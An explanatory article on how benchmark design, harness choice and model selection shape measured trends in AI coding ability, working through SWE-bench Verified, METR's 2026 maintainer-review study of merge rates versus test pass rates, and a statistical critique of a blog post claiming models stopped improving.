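# How the choice of models and harness affects measured trends in AI coding ability

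## What is a capability trend, and what is it made from?

A capability trend is an estimate of how fast AI systems are getting better at some kind of work. For programming it is usually a line through the scores of a few coding agents, plotted against the dates on which their models came out. A coding agent is a language model together with a harness, the software that gives the model tools, prompts, memory and a budget and runs the actions it chooses. (Many papers call the harness a scaffold.)

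In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published the rates at which software maintainers would accept code from five models, and fitted a slowly rising line to them. The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* used the same five rates to conclude that models had not improved at programming for over a year. The two disagree about the line to draw through those rates, and following a single task from bug report to finished chart helps explain why.

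### From a bug report to a point on a chart

Open-source projects keep their code in public repositories. Users report bugs there as issues, and anyone can propose a fix as a pull request, which is a set of changes that the project's maintainers can merge (accept), reject or send back for more work. METR's data are based on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from 12 Python repositories. A human contributor had already fixed each issue in a merged pull request that also contained tests, which are short programs that check whether the code behaves as it should.

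OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) includes one of these issues as an example of a good task. It concerns sympy, a library for symbolic algebra. A user had found that the function `kernS` crashed on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`, because the code used a variable before assigning it a value. The agent gets the issue text and the repository as it stood before the fix, but not the tests.

This issue is in SWE-bench Verified because it passed a screening. OpenAI had 93 developers check 1,699 tasks from the older SWE-bench for vague descriptions and unfair tests. Three developers marked each task, a single severe mark was enough to exclude it, and the screening removed 68.3% of the tasks. The remaining tasks are mostly clear and self-contained. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that nearly half of the issues come from one repository, the web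 framework Django, and that an experienced engineer could fix around 90% of all the issues in under an hour. A trend on SWE-bench Verified is therefore a trend in the ability to make small repairs to well-known Python projects. METR used only 95 of the issues, from the three projects whose maintainers it had recruited. Sympy was not one of them, so only the automated grader assessed the `kernS` task.

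The next decision is what to count as "the model". Recent models often have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much reasoning they do before acting. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) treats GPT-5 at high effort and GPT-5 at minimal effort as two different models.

The harness involves many more decisions. METR took the models' code from the runs behind *SWE-bench Verified*, a results page published by the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch's current harness is a simple loop in which the model takes an action, receives the output with a reminder of its remaining budget, and acts again. The model has a command line, two file-editing tools, a limit of two million uncached tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes), and a prompt with instructions not to alter the tests. It has no network access, and Epoch deletes the repository's later history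 so that the model can't look up the human fix. In February 2026, Epoch upgraded its harness, environments and token limits together and reran key models, whose scores rose significantly. METR's data come from before that upgrade.

Suppose the agent finds the fault in `kernS`, edits the file and submits its code. The grader then runs two groups of tests. Tests in the first group failed before the human fix and should pass with the agent's code; one checks that `kernS` turns the offending text into the right expression. Tests in the second group passed before the fix and should still pass, so a repair that breaks something else counts as a failure. The submission succeeds only if it passes every test in both groups.

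A maintainer may reject code that passes all the tests because it is verbose, ignores the project's conventions or damages something that no test covers. METR estimated that maintainers would reject roughly half of the code that passes, even after adjusting for the reviewers' inconsistency. The same submissions therefore have two scores. The pass rate is the share of tasks on which the agent's code passes the grader's tests, and the merge rate is the share on which a maintainer would accept the code as submitted.

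Developers have averaged scores over different numbers of tasks. Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 do not run reliably on its machines, while the reported score for GPT-5 is based on 477 and the one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. Epoch AI's choice hardly affects the score. When it checked this with GPT-5 Mini, leaving out the 16 tasks changed the score by 0.1 percentage points.

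The average score is then plotted against the model's release date. The harness's age doesn't affect the date, so a harness written in 2026 can raise the score plotted for a 2024 model. Someone also has to choose an inclusion rule, which determines which models or runs of a model are plotted, and the shape of the line to fit. METR used four Anthropic models and one OpenAI model, because Anthropic's models had led the benchmark for most of its history, and fitted a straight line that weights all five equally.

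### The benchmark's retirement

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. Engineers found material faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests were too narrow. For example, the tests for one task from the code checker pylint import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. Other tests were too wide, such as those for a sympy task, which cover three faults although the task describes only one.

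The audit covered only tasks that were hard for o3, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, well above the 5 to 10% that Brand and Denain had estimated eight months earlier. In a later post on coding evaluations, OpenAI gave a plausible reason for such faults: contributors write the tests in a pull request to check one specific change, not to accept every valid solution.

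OpenAI also found contamination. The repositories are public, and developers train models on public code. When OpenAI probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, each reproduced the human fix, or verbatim details of the task, for some issues. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone.

These faults affect a trend in different ways. Tests that reject correct code lower all scores and limit how high they can go. Contamination can make the trend steeper if newer models have had more exposure to the tasks than older ones, and OpenAI believes that recent gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect such exposure. OpenAI did not test METR's five models for contamination, so the effect on their scores is unknown. SWE-bench Verified is no longer a sound measure of newly released models, but it remains the best-documented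 example of how a trend is produced, because test results, maintainers' verdicts and a fairly full record of the settings are available for the same submissions.

### The parts of a score

A simple model of a score separates what the model contributes from what the harness contributes:

score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction + noise

*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) defines each term for an experiment that runs every model in every harness several times. The model effect is a model's average score across all harnesses, minus the overall average. The harness effect is a harness's average score across all models, minus the overall average. The interaction is the average score of a model and harness pair, minus the overall average and both effects. It reflects that a harness may suit one model better than another. Noise is the difference between a single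 run's score and the average for its pair. In the paper's own experiment, which used medical tasks rather than coding, the harness and the interaction together made up about a quarter of the variation.

An invented example with no noise illustrates these terms. Model A scores 40% in a plain harness and 50% in an elaborate one, while model B scores 60% and 62%. The overall average is 53%. The model effects are −8 points for A and +8 for B, and the harness effects are −3 for the plain harness and +3 for the elaborate one. Without an interaction, A in the plain harness would score 53 − 8 − 3 = 42%. It scores 40%, so the interaction for that pair is −2 points. Although this interaction is small, the measured gain from A to B is 20 points in the plain harness and only 12 in the elaborate one.

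METR's data cannot be split like this because each of the five models has one score from one source of runs. A model that is good at programming therefore looks the same on the chart as a model that happens to suit the harness.

Whether an interaction exists also depends partly on the scale. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) leaves the interaction out. It gives each model and each harness an ability and adds the two on the log-odds scale, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of success and the chance of failure. For pairings on SWE-bench Verified that were left out of the fit, this method ranked a success above a failure 93.0% of the time, against 94.9% for a comparison fit that used all the results. Adding the parts therefore works rather well, at least for the agents on those leaderboards, though *Agent Psychometrics* warns that it may stop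 working as developers train models alongside specialised harnesses. But effects that are equal in log-odds are unequal in percentage points, the scale used for METR's line and most other trend lines for coding benchmarks. A harness that adds 0.5 on the log-odds scale raises a 50% chance of success to 62%, but a 90% chance only to 94%.

The noise term also matters, because a measured pass rate depends a good deal on which tasks are in the sample. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models in three harnesses on 642 tasks, and attributes 32% of the variation in outcomes (solved or failed) to the task and only 2.7% to the model. With 95 tasks chosen at random and a true pass rate of 60%, the standard error of the observed rate is about five percentage points.

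### Level and slope

The level of a set of scores is how high they are. The slope is how fast they change with release date, measured here in percentage points per year. METR was confident that scores based on maintainers' verdicts have a lower level than scores based on tests, but called its evidence about the slopes shakier.

Analysts usually compute the slope by least squares, which picks the straight line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. Write tᵢ for the release date of model i in years, yᵢ for its score, and t̄ and ȳ for the averages. The slope b is then

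b = Σ (tᵢ − t̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ (tᵢ − t̄)²

To calculate the slope of the trend line, we multiply each model's difference from the average date by its difference from the average score, add up these products, and divide by the sum of the squared differences from the average date.

For example, an appendix to METR's study lists how many of each model's submissions passed the tests and went to the maintainers. The pass rates below are those counts divided by 95. That denominator is slightly too large for some models because METR excluded about 2% of the submissions as corrupted.

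| Model | Release date | Passed tests | Pass rate | Years from average date | Points from average rate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 30 | 31.6% | −0.80 | −24.2 | 19.41 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 51 | 53.7% | −0.12 | −2.1 | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 60 | 63.2% | +0.12 | +7.4 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 61 | 64.2% | +0.33 | +8.4 | 2.77 |
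| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 63 | 66.3% | +0.47 | +10.5 | 4.99 |

The products add up to 28.3 and the squared date distances to 1.00, so the slope is about 28 percentage points per year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accounts for more than two thirds of the sum of products. It came out eight months before the next model in the set, and the formula gives more weight to points further from the average date.

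The formula also shows that a harness effect doesn't change the slope if it adds the same amount to every model's score. If every score rises by ten points, the level of the trend goes up, but the average also rises by ten, so each score's distance from the average stays the same. But if newer models gain more from their harness than older ones do, the extra gain becomes part of the slope.

### Two questions for one line

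A trend line can be used to measure how fast models improve or how fast the agents that people can actually use improve, and these rates can differ widely. According to OpenAI, GPT-4 scored 2.7% on SWE-bench Lite, an easier set of tasks, in an early harness and 28.3% in a better one called CodeR. The agent fixed about ten times as many issues, but a trend in model ability should count this as no progress because the model was GPT-4 both times.

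Hardy and colleagues treat a good fit between model and harness as signal for a buyer choosing a complete agent, but as error for a researcher ranking the underlying models. They estimated how well rankings would hold up under new conditions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimates were at least 0.935 for fixed pairs of model and harness, but ranged from 0.148 to 0.841 for models. These estimates are about rankings, whereas the slope of a trend depends on the size of the gaps between models as well as their order.

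The obvious way to study models is to hold the harness fixed. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) regard comparisons between models as valid under that condition, and otherwise as a mixture of model and harness effects. Even then, the result applies only to that harness, and the low figures that Hardy and colleagues found for some benchmarks suggest that another harness could rank the models differently. To study usable agents, researchers should instead run each model in the best harness available to its users at the time and count improvements in harnesses as progress.

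METR's line is closer to the first design. It used runs from a single institute, and METR noted that their scores tend to be lower than those developers publish. In autumn 2025, a programmer using Claude Sonnet 4.5 through Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, was working with a different agent from the one whose code the maintainers reviewed.

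## What did maintainers find when they reviewed agents' pull requests?

For METR's study of March 2026, four open-source maintainers reviewed code from five models without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. Even after a correction for the maintainers' inconsistency, the share of code they would merge was on average 24.2 percentage points lower than the share that passed the automated grader. The maintainers' merge rate also rose more slowly with model release date than the grader's pass rate did, by a difference of 9.6 percentage points per year, but the evidence for this slower rise is much weaker.

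### A smaller experiment in 2025

The study followed a randomised trial in early 2025 in which experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them, although models were by then solving about half of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a first attempt to explain this discrepancy. Researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in a basic harness, 18 issues from two large repositories in the trial, stdlib-js and hypothesis. Its code passed the human contributors' tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points. The researchers then reviewed one submission for each of 15 issues and judged that none was ready to merge.

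Only four of those 15 submissions had passed the tests, so the experiment provided very little evidence about code that passes. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each one mergeable, about a third of the time the original fixes had taken, but described these estimates as very rough. The reviewers were METR staff rather than the projects' maintainers, and the experiment tested only one model, so it could not show a trend.

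The 2026 study used real maintainers, more models and many more issues, but the issues were much easier. The human fixes changed about 17 lines of code on average, compared with more than 500 in the earlier experiment, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

### How the maintainers reviewed the code

METR recruited the maintainers by cold email and paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. The five models' pass rates on the 95 issues from these projects were close to those on the whole benchmark.

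The maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests from agents. The main results come from the 265 that had passed the automated grader. The other 31 had failed, and served as a check on the grader. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which METR picked at random from the 95. The maintainers knew that people had written some of the pull requests, but not which ones. They may still have recognised a fix that their own project had merged, or guessed from the style of a pull request that a model had written it.

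Maintainers reviewed the pull requests on GitHub, in private copies of the repositories as they stood before each fix. For each pull request, a maintainer accepted it or requested changes, gave the main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close the code was to being mergeable, from 0 to 100%.

This differed from ordinary review in two ways. First, projects normally use continuous integration, a service that automatically runs tests and style checks on every new pull request. It does not work on such old versions of the code, so METR instead told the maintainers that the submissions had passed a grader built from tests. Second, METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any. This was a large concession, since 14 of the 15 submissions in the 2025 experiment had lacked adequate tests.

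Each maintainer could see the same issue several times, with code from different models, and might have become stricter or more lenient along the way. To check this, METR divided the reviews into waves, with each issue appearing at most once per wave. The chance of acceptance rose by 1.6 percentage points per wave (standard error 3.7), so there is no sign that the order mattered.

The maintainers did not review most of the code that had failed the tests. METR counted all of it as rejected, which is correct only if the grader never fails code that a maintainer would have merged. The 31 failed submissions in the sample covered 27 issues, and the grader had wrongly rejected valid code for one of them, or 3.7%. Correcting for this error rate barely changed the results. But the sample was small and not random, and one case in 27 is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as 19%. OpenAI's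 audit of the benchmark also found many tests that were too narrow, which is another reason to suspect that the rate is higher.

Such errors would affect the older models most. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed the tests on about 65 issues and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on about 32. If the same share of each model's failures was mergeable, correcting the errors should raise the older model's merge rate by about twice as many percentage points as the newer one's. The trend in merge rates would then be flatter than METR measured.

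### The golden baseline

All 47 human fixes had passed the tests, and maintainers had previously merged them, but the maintainers in the study accepted only about 68%. Most of the rest were close to acceptance. The average human fix got a progress rating of about 90%, and around 85% of the fixes got 80% or more. METR concluded that the last step to acceptance depends partly on the reviewer's taste.

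It calls the 68% the golden baseline and uses it to correct the models' scores:

corrected merge rate = raw merge rate / golden baseline

The maintainers would probably accept only about 68% of a model's submissions even if all of them were as good as human fixes that had already been merged. Dividing a model's merge rate by 0.68 corrects for this, so a corrected rate of 100% means parity with the human fixes. For example, if maintainers accept a model's code on 34% of the issues, its corrected merge rate is 0.34 / 0.68 = 50%. Pass rates need no correction, because all the human fixes pass the tests.

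The correction relies on maintainers judging agents' code as inconsistently as they judge human code. It also accounts for good code they rejected, but not for poor code they accepted.

The baseline is an estimate from 47 reviews, with a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 81%. A raw merge rate of 34% could therefore correspond to a corrected rate between 42% and 62%. METR's published standard errors don't include this uncertainty.

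In LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), Simon Ritter of the Java company Azul objects that good or bad style "comes down to the maintainer's opinion". The golden baseline partly addresses this objection by adjusting for how strict the reviewers were on average, but it can't show whether four other maintainers would have preferred different models.

### How far merge rates fell below pass rates

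The average gap between the pass rate and the corrected merge rate is 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7, so it is about nine standard errors from zero. Without the correction, the gap is 34.9 points. The correction divides the merge rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%, and that increase equals the 10.7-point difference between the two gaps. This implies an average raw merge rate of about 10.7 / 0.47, or 23%, a corrected merge rate of about 33%, and a pass rate of about 58%.

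The same averages explain why accounts of the study give different rejection rates. Maintainers rejected about 60% of the code that had passed the tests, and LeadDev accordingly reported a range of half to two thirds, depending on the model. After the correction, the rejection rate is about 42%, which METR describes as roughly half.

The corrected gap is more informative than the raw gap. Every submission that failed the tests counts as a rejection, so the raw merge rate cannot exceed the pass rate, and some raw gap was almost inevitable. The corrected gap would be zero if maintainers accepted agents' passing code as often as they accepted the human fixes.

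METR repeated the analysis in several ways, shown in the table below. The level gap is the pass rate minus the merge rate, averaged over the models. The slope gap is the yearly rise in the pass rate minus the yearly rise in the merge rate, so a positive number means that merge rates rose more slowly. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Analysis | Level gap (points) | Slope gap (points per year) |
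|---|---|---|
| Main analysis, with the correction | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Without the correction | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Progress of at least 80% in place of merging, without the correction | 23.8 (2.0) | 12.3 (4.0) |
| State-of-the-art models only | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn only | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx only | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest only | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

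The level gap is large in every row. Even the smallest, in scikit-learn, is about four standard errors from zero. The gap would also remain if the golden baseline were somewhat lower or higher, averaging about 16 points with a baseline of 55% and about 30 points with a baseline of 81%.

### Why maintainers rejected code that passed

The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection. The mildest was poor code quality. The more serious reasons were that the submission broke other parts of the project or did not fix the reported problem. In the last case, the tests had missed something basic, so the gap between the two scores was not only due to style.

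Maintainers' reasons for rejecting pull requests changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more submissions that passed without properly fixing the issue. Claude Opus 4 passed on nine more issues than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but its merge rate barely rose. Most of its progress was code that now passed the tests and failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on just three more issues than Opus 4, and most of its improvement was in code quality.

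GPT-5 passed the tests about as often as Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, but METR found that its code quality was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models'. Because GPT-5 comes near the end of the series, including it lowers the trend in merge rates but has little effect on the trend in pass rates.

### The same results as time horizons

METR also expressed the scores as time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success, where length is the time a skilled person would need. METR estimated it by fitting a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the logarithm of task length, then finding the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

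| Model | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon is six or seven times as long when measured by tests as when measured by maintainers' decisions. Each model has a longer horizon than the one before it when measured by tests, but by maintainers' decisions GPT-5 is level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out almost 14 months earlier.

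The individual horizons are rough estimates. SWE-bench Verified records task lengths only as ranges, such as 15 minutes to an hour, and METR replaced each range with its geometric mean, 30 minutes in this example. According to Brand and Denain, 39% of the tasks take less than 15 minutes and 52% take from 15 minutes to an hour. Because the lengths vary so little, the fitted curve often reaches a 50% success rate only beyond the range of the data.

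The ranges are also only annotators' guesses. Brand and Denain report that when METR had engineers fix four issues from the shortest range, the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four issues are too few to recalibrate the scale, but they suggest that the absolute horizons could be very wrong. The contrast between the two columns is more trustworthy because both use the same task lengths.

The horizons provide almost no information about the rate of progress. The estimated difference between the two doubling times was 9.8 months, with a confidence interval from 158 months in one direction to 2 months in the other. METR wrote that an interval this wide is hard to take seriously.

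### What the gap does and does not mean

METR's main claim is that a benchmark pass rate of 60% does not mean an agent can resolve 60% of a project's issues to its maintainers' satisfaction, and that forecasters should treat such scores as one piece of evidence among several. METR still considers benchmarks useful for comparing models.

It also doesn't claim that the models couldn't write mergeable code. Each agent submitted its work once and got no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a pull request after the first review. The golden baseline doesn't remove this difference, because the human fixes were final versions that had already been reviewed. Many of the code-quality rejections were over conventions that a better prompt might have covered. A more realistic study would measure how long a person and an agent each take to reach a version that the maintainer accepts.

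Joel Becker, one of the study's four authors, played down the gap's long-term importance. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports his view that, with AI capabilities doubling every three to six months, even a tenfold gap would soon close. He may be right, but his argument assumes that the ability to write mergeable code grows about as fast as the abilities whose doubling times he cites. The study could test this assumption only through its slopes, which are its least certain result.

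METR's *Notes*, a running list of its shorter publications, includes no repeat of the study with models newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Did merge rates rise more slowly?

METR reported the difference between the slopes with and without the correction. The slopes themselves follow from those two numbers. Let T be the yearly rise in the pass rate and M the yearly rise in the raw merge rate, both in percentage points. Then

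T − M = 15.5

T − M / 0.68 = 9.6

Subtracting the second line from the first gives M / 0.68 − M = 5.9, or 0.47 × M = 5.9, so M is about 12.5. T is then about 28, which agrees with the slope calculated earlier from the number of submissions that passed. The corrected merge slope is 12.5 / 0.68, or about 18. In METR's fit, the test pass rate therefore rose by about 28 points per year, and the merge rate rose by about 12.5 points per year, or 18 after correction.

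The corrected difference is 9.6 points, with a standard error of 5.5. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 20, so the data are just compatible with no difference. The uncorrected difference of 15.5 points is more than three standard errors from zero, but the raw merge rate is on a compressed scale, a problem the corrected figure avoids. A model whose code was as good as the human fixes would have a raw merge rate of about 68%, so an equal improvement in quality produces a smaller rise than it would on a scale that goes up to 100%.

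The uncertain golden baseline makes the slope gap even harder to estimate. A baseline of 55% would reduce the gap to about 5 points per year, and one of 81% would increase it to about 13.

Merge rates rose more slowly than pass rates in percentage points, but slightly faster relative to their averages. The pass rate averaged 58% and rose each year by about 49% of that average. The merge rate averaged 23% and rose by 12.5 percentage points a year, or about 55% of its average. Both scales are valid, so writers should specify the scale when they describe mergeability as improving more slowly.

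The results also differ across the three projects. In Sphinx and pytest, merge rates rose more than 20 points per year more slowly than pass rates. In scikit-learn, they rose 12.1 points per year faster, although that figure is only 1.2 standard errors from zero. The estimates for scikit-learn and Sphinx are more than two and a half standard errors apart, which would be unusual if the projects had the same underlying trend. The difference might come from the code or from the maintainers who reviewed it, but we can't tell which, because only one maintainer reviewed code for each of Sphinx and pytest.

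The published standard errors do not cover the choice of models either. METR calculated them by repeatedly resampling the submissions while keeping the same five models, so they indicate only how much the slope might change if those models produced new submissions.

This matters little for the level gap, which is an average over hundreds of submissions. The slope gap depends on how the difference between pass rate and merge rate changes across only five release dates, four of which fall within about seven months of each other. When METR kept only the models that were state of the art at release, which excluded only GPT-5, the slope gap fell from 9.6 to 4.1 points per year and its standard error rose to 12.1. That result is consistent with merge rates rising anywhere from 20 points per year faster than pass rates to 28 points slower. METR gave it as the reason for treating the slower rise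 in merge rates with caution.

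## How far can one model move the merge-rate trend?

The merge-rate trend is as sensitive to the choice of models as the slope gap is. With only five data points, one model can make the difference between a steep rise and no rise. This limits what anyone can conclude from the trend, including whether progress has stopped.

### The argument for no improvement

The Entropic Thoughts post sets the pass rates aside and looks only at METR's merge rates. METR drew a gentle rise through them, but the post describes them instead as a single jump towards the end of 2024, followed by a flat stretch. It tests this description by comparing how well three curves predict the five rates: METR's rising line, a step from a low level before the jump to a higher one after it, and a constant that gives every model the same merge rate.

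| Curve | Average squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rising line | 0.0129 | 11.4 points |
| Step | 0.0117 | 10.8 points |
| Constant | 0.0100 | 10.0 points |

The errors are squared differences between predicted and actual merge rates, with the rates written as fractions. The post calls them Brier scores, a term that usually refers to forecasts of yes-or-no events. The typical miss is the square root of the error, converted to percentage points. Both curves that are flat after early 2025 had smaller errors than the rising line. The author concluded that merge rates had not risen since then, and that language models had therefore not improved at programming for over a year.

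However, the flat stretch in the data lasts seven months rather than a year, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. The post counts up to its publication in March 2026, but METR had no models from the last five months of that period.

The author openly leans towards this conclusion. Entropic Thoughts' *LLMs are not getting better, SQL in Haskell, and maths!* (2026), the newsletter that announced the post, describes the author as a pessimist about data who treats a slight apparent rise as no trend. This rule is a reasonable defence against hype, but it leads to the same verdict whether progress is slow or absent.

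### How leave-one-out testing works

The simplest curve, a constant, came out best in the post. This can happen because the author scored each curve on models that weren't used to fit it. On the data used for fitting, a line always does at least as well as a constant, because a constant is a line with a slope of zero. One reader of the post therefore suspected a calculation error.

Leave-one-out testing instead scores a curve on models that were not used to fit it. The analyst removes one model, fits the curve to the rest, predicts the missing score and records the squared error, then repeats this for each model and averages the errors. A curve that follows chance variations in four scores will tend to predict the fifth badly, so the simpler curve can have the smaller error.

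This example uses the time horizons that METR calculated from the maintainers' decisions. Horizons grow by multiplication, so the example uses their base-2 logarithms, where an increase of one unit is one doubling. Each model's prediction below comes from a curve fitted to the other four.

| Model left out | Actual horizon | Predicted by line | Predicted by constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 minutes | 5.1 minutes | 4.4 minutes |
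| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6 minutes | 3.0 minutes | 3.4 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 4 minutes | 4.1 minutes | 3.7 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 minutes | 6.7 minutes | 4.4 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 minutes | 3.6 minutes | 3.1 minutes |

The constant predicts horizons better than the line, as it did merge rates, with an average squared error of 1.03 compared with 1.44. The line's error is largest for GPT-5. A line fitted to the other four models rises fairly fast and predicts more than three times GPT-5's actual horizon.

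The difference between the two errors is 0.40, with a standard error of 0.37 if we treat the five models as a random sample. That standard error is doubtful. *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC* (2015) warns that such figures are hard to interpret in small samples. *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison* (2020) lists three situations where estimates of this uncertainty can perform poorly: the curves make similar predictions, the data contain outliers that the curves don't allow for, or there are few observations. METR's data have few observations and a probable outlier, GPT-5, and the three curves in the post have almost the same typical miss.

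### Leverage

A least-squares line through the logarithms of the same five horizons rises by 0.87 doublings per year, a doubling time of about 14 months. To show how much this growth rate depends on each model, the next table gives the result of refitting the line without each model in turn, along with that model's leverage.

| Model left out | Doublings per year | Doubling time | Leverage of that model |
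|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 14 months | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.21 | none (slight fall) | 0.84 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.99 | 12 months | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.88 | 14 months | 0.21 |
| GPT-5 | 1.44 | 8 months | 0.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.32 | 37 months | 0.42 |

Leverage measures how strongly a point pulls the line towards itself. For model i among n models, with release date tᵢ and average date t̄, it is

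hᵢ = 1/n + (tᵢ − t̄)² / Σ (tⱼ − t̄)²

This formula uses only the release dates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 0.80 years before the average date, and the five models' squared distances from that date add up to 1.00, so its leverage is 0.20 + 0.64 = 0.84. If its horizon were one doubling longer, the fitted line would rise by 0.84 of a doubling at its release date. The leverages in a straight-line fit always add up to 2, so this model has more than 40% of the total.

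A high-leverage point can shift a trend line substantially and still lie close to it. The line fitted to all five models gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet a horizon of 2.3 minutes, close to its actual 2 minutes, but a line fitted to only the other four gives 5.1 minutes. The five-model line passes close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet mainly because no other models are nearby to influence the fit.

How far the slope moves when a model is left out also depends on how far that model lies from the line. If eᵢ is the vertical distance from the full line, leaving out model i lowers the slope by

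(tᵢ − t̄) × eᵢ / [(1 − hᵢ) × Σ (tⱼ − t̄)²]

GPT-5 has less leverage than the average model, but leaving it out raises the growth rate by two thirds because its horizon is 2 minutes, compared with 4.6 minutes on the fitted line. Leaving out Claude Opus 4 barely changes the growth rate, because it lies almost exactly on the line and near the middle of the date range.

These growth rates are only an illustration. METR rounded the horizons to whole minutes, so a horizon of 2 minutes could be anything from 1.5 to 2.5. Rounding alone could put the doubling time across all five models anywhere between 9 and 30 months.

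### Why a constant can have the smallest error

Leverage also explains why a line fitted to so few points does badly in leave-one-out testing. Suppose that models improve along a straight line and that each model's score scatters around it with standard deviation σ. The expected squared error in predicting a left-out model i is then σ² / (1 − hᵢ). This is about 6.2σ² for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because the line must extrapolate back eight months from four models that span only seven. For the other models it is between 1.3σ² and 1.7σ². The average over all five is about 2.4σ².

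Fitting a constant requires only an average, which is much less sensitive to any one model, but ignoring the slope b adds error. With METR's release dates, the constant's expected squared error is 1.25σ² + 0.31b². The line therefore has the smaller expected error only if b is more than about 1.9 times σ.

METR's raw merge rates rose by about 12.5 points per year. Even if that were the true slope, a constant would on average predict better than a line unless the scatter were below about 6.5 points. Sampling error on 95 issues alone contributes more than 4 points to the scatter, and real differences between models from different developers add to it. For the time horizons, the scatter is about 0.9 doublings, so a line could be expected to predict better than a constant only if the true doubling time were shorter than seven months.

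*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) states that, in general, the variance of a leave-one-out estimate depends on how much one observation changes the fit. Its simulations used data sets of 80 observations, whereas METR's data has five, one of which has a leverage of 0.84.

Taken literally, the post's ranking would also rule out the jump that the author saw on the chart in late 2024. The constant had the smallest error of the three curves, and it implies that nothing improved between June 2024 and September 2025. The author used the constant only as further support for a flat second half, but the test scored each curve on all five models. If the result is not good evidence against the jump, it is also not good evidence against a slow rise.

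The test can still favour the line when a rise is large and regular. On the pass rates of the same five models, the line typically misses by about 6 points and the constant by about 16. So the post did find a real difference between the two series, with merge rates much more irregular relative to their rise. Much of that irregularity may come from GPT-5. Without it, the line's error on the horizons falls to 0.33, compared with 1.00 for the constant, which reverses their ranking.

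Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well eight curves predicted four series of capability scores, each longer than the merge-rate series. It fitted each curve to at least four or five data points before predicting later ones, then tested whether dropping a single observation would change which curve did best. With only five merge rates, the same minimum would leave at most one to predict. On the horizons, a constant does best, but dropping a single observation can change that.

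Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of the four measures, one of them METR's main series of time horizons. The merge rate could still be flat, because those three measures cover mathematics and programming tasks whose answers a computer can check, while the merge rate depends on maintainers' opinions of pull requests. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up where correctness is harder to verify.

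### The problem with the step

The author chose the step after looking at the plot, which gave the step an advantage that leave-one-out testing does not remove. Each time the test left out a model, the curve was fitted without that model's score, but the score had already influenced where the author put the step. A fairer test would refit the step's position each time, using only the remaining models.

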